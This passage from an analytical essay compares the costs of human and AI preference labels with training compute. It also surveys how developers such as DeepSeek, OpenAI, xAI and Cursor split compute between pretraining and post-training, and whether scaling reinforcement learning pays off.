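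Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. They added up the revenue of large labelling companies and compared it with the compute cost of leading models released that year. The true ratio could easily be below one, because the revenue includes data that no released model used and the compute figure covers only final training runs, not experiments.

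Their two case studies depend on an assumed price of about $100 per label. At that price, the 140,000 training problems for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning cost about $500,000 in compute, would have cost $14 million. This figure assumes that people were paid to produce the data, and MiniMax may have paid far less. Pretraining data would also be expensive on that assumption. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) argue that fair pay for the people who wrote the training text should be the largest cost of a language model, although developers seldom pay them anything.

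### Replacing people with AI judges

The gap in price matters only if AI labels are good enough. Lee and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2, a family of Google models. They trained one reward model on people's comparisons and another on a large PaLM 2 model's judgements of the same kinds of response. They used each reward model to train a smaller PaLM 2 model, then asked people to rank the results.

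| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI feedback was statistically significant. On a separate test of harmlessness, people judged 88% of responses harmless after training on AI feedback and 76% after training on human feedback. On summaries, training with an AI labeller no larger than the model being trained worked nearly as well, with a 68% win rate over SFT. Combining AI and human labels did no better than using human labels alone.

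This is good evidence for two fairly simple tasks, but the AI labels depended on earlier human work, because PaLM 2 had already been instruction-tuned. The experiment used models from 2023, and Lambert argues in *Lecture 7* that synthetic data became reliable enough for post-training only with models as capable as GPT-4, so newer AI labellers may do better. But AI judges favour long answers and make mistakes about which answer follows an instruction, and these flaws could do more harm on harder requests.

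Lambert describes human preferences as noisy but not very biased, and AI preferences as the reverse. Buying more labels can overcome noise but not bias. If people choose the better of two kinds of answer only 55% of the time, enough comparisons will still show which kind is better. If an AI judge consistently prefers the worse kind, more labels only reinforce the reward model's mistake, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give that kind of answer. It therefore makes sense to use AI for most labels and pay people to check where its judgements go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, including conditions under which this recovers people's preferences.

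Developers can label answers to some instructions without human judges. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* that a developer can ask a model for one answer with a constraint, such as using only lower-case letters, and one without it. A program then checks which answer meets the constraint, so the label is free. The leading developers have not disclosed how much human feedback they still use.

### A worked example

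Suppose a developer pretrains a model with as much compute as GPT-3 and then buys comparisons for RLHF. The example assumes that:

- pretraining takes 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP
- each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100
- an hour on one chip costs $2
- the developer buys 100,000 human comparisons at $5 each
- RLHF and SFT together take 65 petaflop/s-days, as they did for the largest InstructGPT

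Pretraining then takes about 219,000 chip-hours and costs $440,000. The comparisons cost $500,000, and the compute for alignment training costs about $8,000. Alignment training uses 1.8% as much compute as pretraining but accounts for about 54% of the money. If inefficient use of chips made the $8,000 ten times higher, that share would rise only to about 57%. The example leaves out salaries, failed runs, written answers and the reward model.

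OpenAI's statement that InstructGPT cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did can still be right, because computing was far more expensive in 2020. The result also depends heavily on the price of a label and the size of the pretraining run:

| Price per comparison | Cost of 100,000 | Compared with the $440,000 run | Compared with a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 (AI) | $1,000 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
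| $0.67 | $67,000 | 15% | 0.15% |
| $5 | $500,000 | 114% | 1.1% |
| $10 | $1,000,000 | 229% | 2.3% |
| $100 (expert) | $10,000,000 | 2,290% | 23% |

Having a person compare two answers doesn't cost more just because the model is larger, so labels take a smaller share of the budget as spending on pretraining grows. But comparisons do cost more if a stronger model's answers are so good that only experts can judge them.

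The best split depends on what each dollar adds as well as on these costs. The rule b / (a + b) from the compute problem works for money too, if a and b are the gains from the same proportional increase in spending on each side. In OpenAI's summarisation experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1% (b), and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8% (a). If both sizes train on the same amount of text, doubling the size doubles the cost of pretraining. Comparisons should then get roughly 1.1 / (1.1 + 1.8), or 38%, of the money for building a reward model. That figure is for a reward model's accuracy on one task, not for how well the final model follows instructions. It also assumes that the developer has to pay for pretraining. A developer who already has a large enough base model can spend nearly the whole budget on comparisons.

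## How do AI developers divide their compute in practice?

In 2022, alignment training for the largest InstructGPT used 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describing the models of 2020 to 2023 as pretrained "with a tiny bit of other training on top". By 2026, some developers were using more compute after pretraining than during it. Most of the increase seems to have gone to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, so the increase is a poor measure of how much compute developers now use to teach models to do what users ask.

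### What developers have published

Few developers give figures for both stages. The Chinese company DeepSeek does so for two models, in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* compare the stages without exact numbers. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went to extra training and reinforcement learning. The estimates for Gemini and Qwen come from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

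| Model | Year | Compute after pretraining, as a share of pretraining compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175B | 2022 | 1.8% | Developer |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 0.2% | Developer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Under 5% | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Roughly 100% | Developer, no exact figure |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Over 10% | Developer |
| Qwen models | 2026 | About 5% | Outside estimate |
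| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | Over 100% | Developer, no exact figure |
| Composer 2.5 | 2026 | About 570% | Calculated from the 85% |

The most precise figures are for DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, or about $10,000 at $2 an hour. The post-training figure probably leaves a lot out, because DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from its R1 models, and 5,000 hours is unlikely to cover training those models.

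A year later, DeepSeek reported that post-training V3.2 took more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. If that percentage is relative to V3's pretraining, V3.2's post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times as many as V3's. The company's researchers argue that open models had fallen behind partly because their developers used too little compute for post-training, and they expect that using more would improve reasoning further.

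xAI's wording is vaguer. It ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, using over ten times as much compute as before. That could describe the number of chips or the total amount of arithmetic. A chart from the launch video, which Ord reproduces in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), suggests that the two stages used similar amounts of compute.

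Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as Composer 1, but with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. If nearly all of Composer 1.5's post-training was reinforcement learning, Composer 1's reinforcement learning must have used around 5% as much compute as pretraining, or somewhat more.

The 570% for Composer 2.5 holds only if the remaining 15% of the compute was the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor started from. Another company, Moonshot, had already paid for that pretraining, so Cursor never had to choose between the two stages, and the ratio combines two companies' compute. The 85% also seems to include continued pretraining, which is still next-token prediction. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI in May 2026, using ten times the total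 compute. For that model, the developers do have to decide how much compute to use for each stage.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The best-known example of a developer favouring post-training is GPT-5, though the evidence is an outside estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT to take less compute to train than its predecessor. By this estimate, OpenAI took a smaller pretrained model and put much more compute into its post-training.

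Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. When post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, tripling it adds only about 2% to total compute, while tripling pretraining nearly triples the total.

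In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate, in line with Epoch AI's central figure for o1.

This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time. Post-training a larger model takes more and slower experiments, and it needs suitable training tasks, which people have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Kourabi and Patel, also outside analysts, claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base model. If so, 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's main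 models came from post-training alone.

A shortage of chips may also have mattered. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Keeping up the earlier growth in compute between GPT generations would have required a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, tying up at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed its GPUs for experiments and for serving users.

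Epoch AI didn't expect the pattern to last. On one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. At that point, tripling post-training compute would double total training compute instead of adding only a little to it. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

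### What the additional compute is for

The newest figures come from a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their compute, shown in Lambert's (2026) November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% of the total to 7%, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections or estimates, and the total includes compute for serving users.

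The training tasks that developers describe tend to teach skills such as coding and searching for information, which suggests that alignment training has not overtaken pretraining. xAI expanded its "verifiable training data" from mathematics and coding to other fields. Cursor's models write software. Kourabi and Patel report that the training environments in most demand are for coding, and that copies of websites on which models practise using a computer often cost about $20,000 each. Of the roughly 85,000 tasks for agents in DeepSeek-V3.2's training, about 50,000 involve searching for information and 25,000 involve fixing software.

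DeepSeek combines reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning. Programs score the reasoning and agent tasks, and an AI grader scores general requests using criteria written for each prompt. The company gives no separate compute figure for general requests, and their share can't be worked out from a total for the whole stage.

A chart from Microsoft AI, which Lambert also shows, gives some idea of the likely proportions. It covers a million attempts at training tasks from one day of a production run:

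| Type of task | Median time per attempt | Median turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If a developer ran equal numbers of attempts at these seven kinds of task, and each attempt took the median time for its kind, instruction following would take less than 1% of the total time. The chart doesn't show the real mix of tasks, and time is only a rough guide to compute because agents often wait for tools to finish. Still, a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean that a developer neglects instruction following, since it could train on a great many ordinary requests while adding little to its total compute.

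Some of the agent tasks also teach instruction following. In one DeepSeek example, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs at least 800 yuan, that day's lunch and dinner together must cost under 350 yuan and both restaurants need at least four stars, with other limits for cheaper hotels. A program checks the plan. DeepSeek reports that its agent training improved instruction following in that kind of setting.

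Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on its style of communication. When the model wrote something like a confusing explanation, the developers inserted a short hint at that point and calculated how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next words. They then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. Cursor says the new model follows complex instructions more reliably, but doesn't say how much of its compute it used for this method.

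The share of compute that serves instruction following is unknown, and it is unclear what should count toward it. The share may be tiny if only training on preferences counts, but it could be a large part of reinforcement learning if the definition includes every task in which a model has to meet a user's conditions.

### Final runs and research compute

Most published ratios describe the training run behind a released model, which is a small part of what a company spends on developing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final training runs with total development spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. The OpenAI figure is an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

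| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. The exact shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to convert estimates of FLOP into dollars. About 40% of the cost of MiniMax's final runs comes from one video model, whose compute they could only guess. Excluding video models, final runs fall to about 12% of MiniMax's total, with a 90% range of 6% to 24%. But even if the estimates were off by a factor of two, final runs would still be less than half of the total at all three companies.

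This makes a published ratio hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research compute, of which $9 million goes to the final pretraining run and $1 million to the final post-training run. Post-training is 10% of the spending on final runs. But the other $90 million could have gone entirely to experiments in either pretraining or post-training, so post-training's share of all research compute could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. DeepSeek's figure of just over 10% and the estimate of 55% for Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore differ partly because they count different things.

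Post-training probably takes more trial and error than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of this fully open model ran each post-training stage several times because there is less theory to predict good settings, especially for reinforcement learning. Post-training took about nine days including those repeated runs, and pretraining still accounted for most of the GPU-hours.

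Recent recipes also make it unclear which training to count. For V3.2, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with a lot of reinforcement learning, and then used their answers to train the final model. Lambert describes recipes of this kind as typical of 2026. Including the specialists' training can considerably change the final model's ratio of post-training to pretraining compute.

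Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in dollars or FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs about two to seven times as much as a FLOP of pretraining. If reinforcement learning used 10% of a final run's FLOP, it would account for roughly 20% to 44% of the run's cost.

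Companies must also keep enough chips to serve their users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

### Is more reinforcement learning worth it?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that developers have already made the gains that take little compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, showing its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart fits this estimate, showing that a 10,000-fold increase in compute across o1 and o3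 raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile because it started from almost no compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord is also concerned about the cost of using the model. Comparing two versions of Claude, Ord found that reinforcement learning helped only modestly when answers stayed the same length. Most of the gain came from chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, which raise the cost of every answer. InstructGPT's alignment training lowered the cost of use, because it let users drop the long prompts that GPT-3 needed.

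Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the benefits of reinforcement learning come largely through longer answers, but disputes how long the added cost lasts. The price of reaching a given level of ability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. A task that costs $50,000 today could cost $500 in two years if prices fell tenfold each year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold.

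Falling prices help users who can wait, but those who always want the newest abilities will keep paying the high initial price, so Ord's point still holds for them. Epoch AI also accepts that the decline may slow, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less reliable than you would expect from their benchmark scores.

The reply's second objection is that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. The o1 charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, although Ord found a later version that includes the relative scale. A stronger point is that better algorithms can make the curve steeper. Epoch AI cites much smaller experiments in which a newer method improved more than twice as fast as a standard one. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was such a small part of the budget.

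Tillman (2026) observes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. Developers may therefore get more from reinforcement learning than the training curves suggest, but only by using even more compute each time the model runs.

Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning would produce the same gain as a hundredfold increase in pretraining. A tenfold increase in pretraining is then worth three times as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The rule b / (a + b), where a and b are the gains from those tenfold increases in pretraining and reinforcement learning, gives reinforcement learning 25% of the compute. This is within the 20% to 28% range from the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, although the agreement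 may be a coincidence. If newer algorithms have doubled b, the share rises to 40%.

Even on the pessimistic estimate, developers were right to move well beyond the 1% that was usual before 2024. Going far past half is harder to justify on these numbers, unless reinforcement learning teaches skills that pretraining can't. Epoch AI thinks it does, at least for some long tasks that earlier models couldn't complete however long they worked. But all of this concerns mathematics, coding and similar work. Epoch AI earlier estimated that reasoning training has almost no benefit for creative writing, so b and the best share for this kind of reinforcement learning would both be close to zero there.
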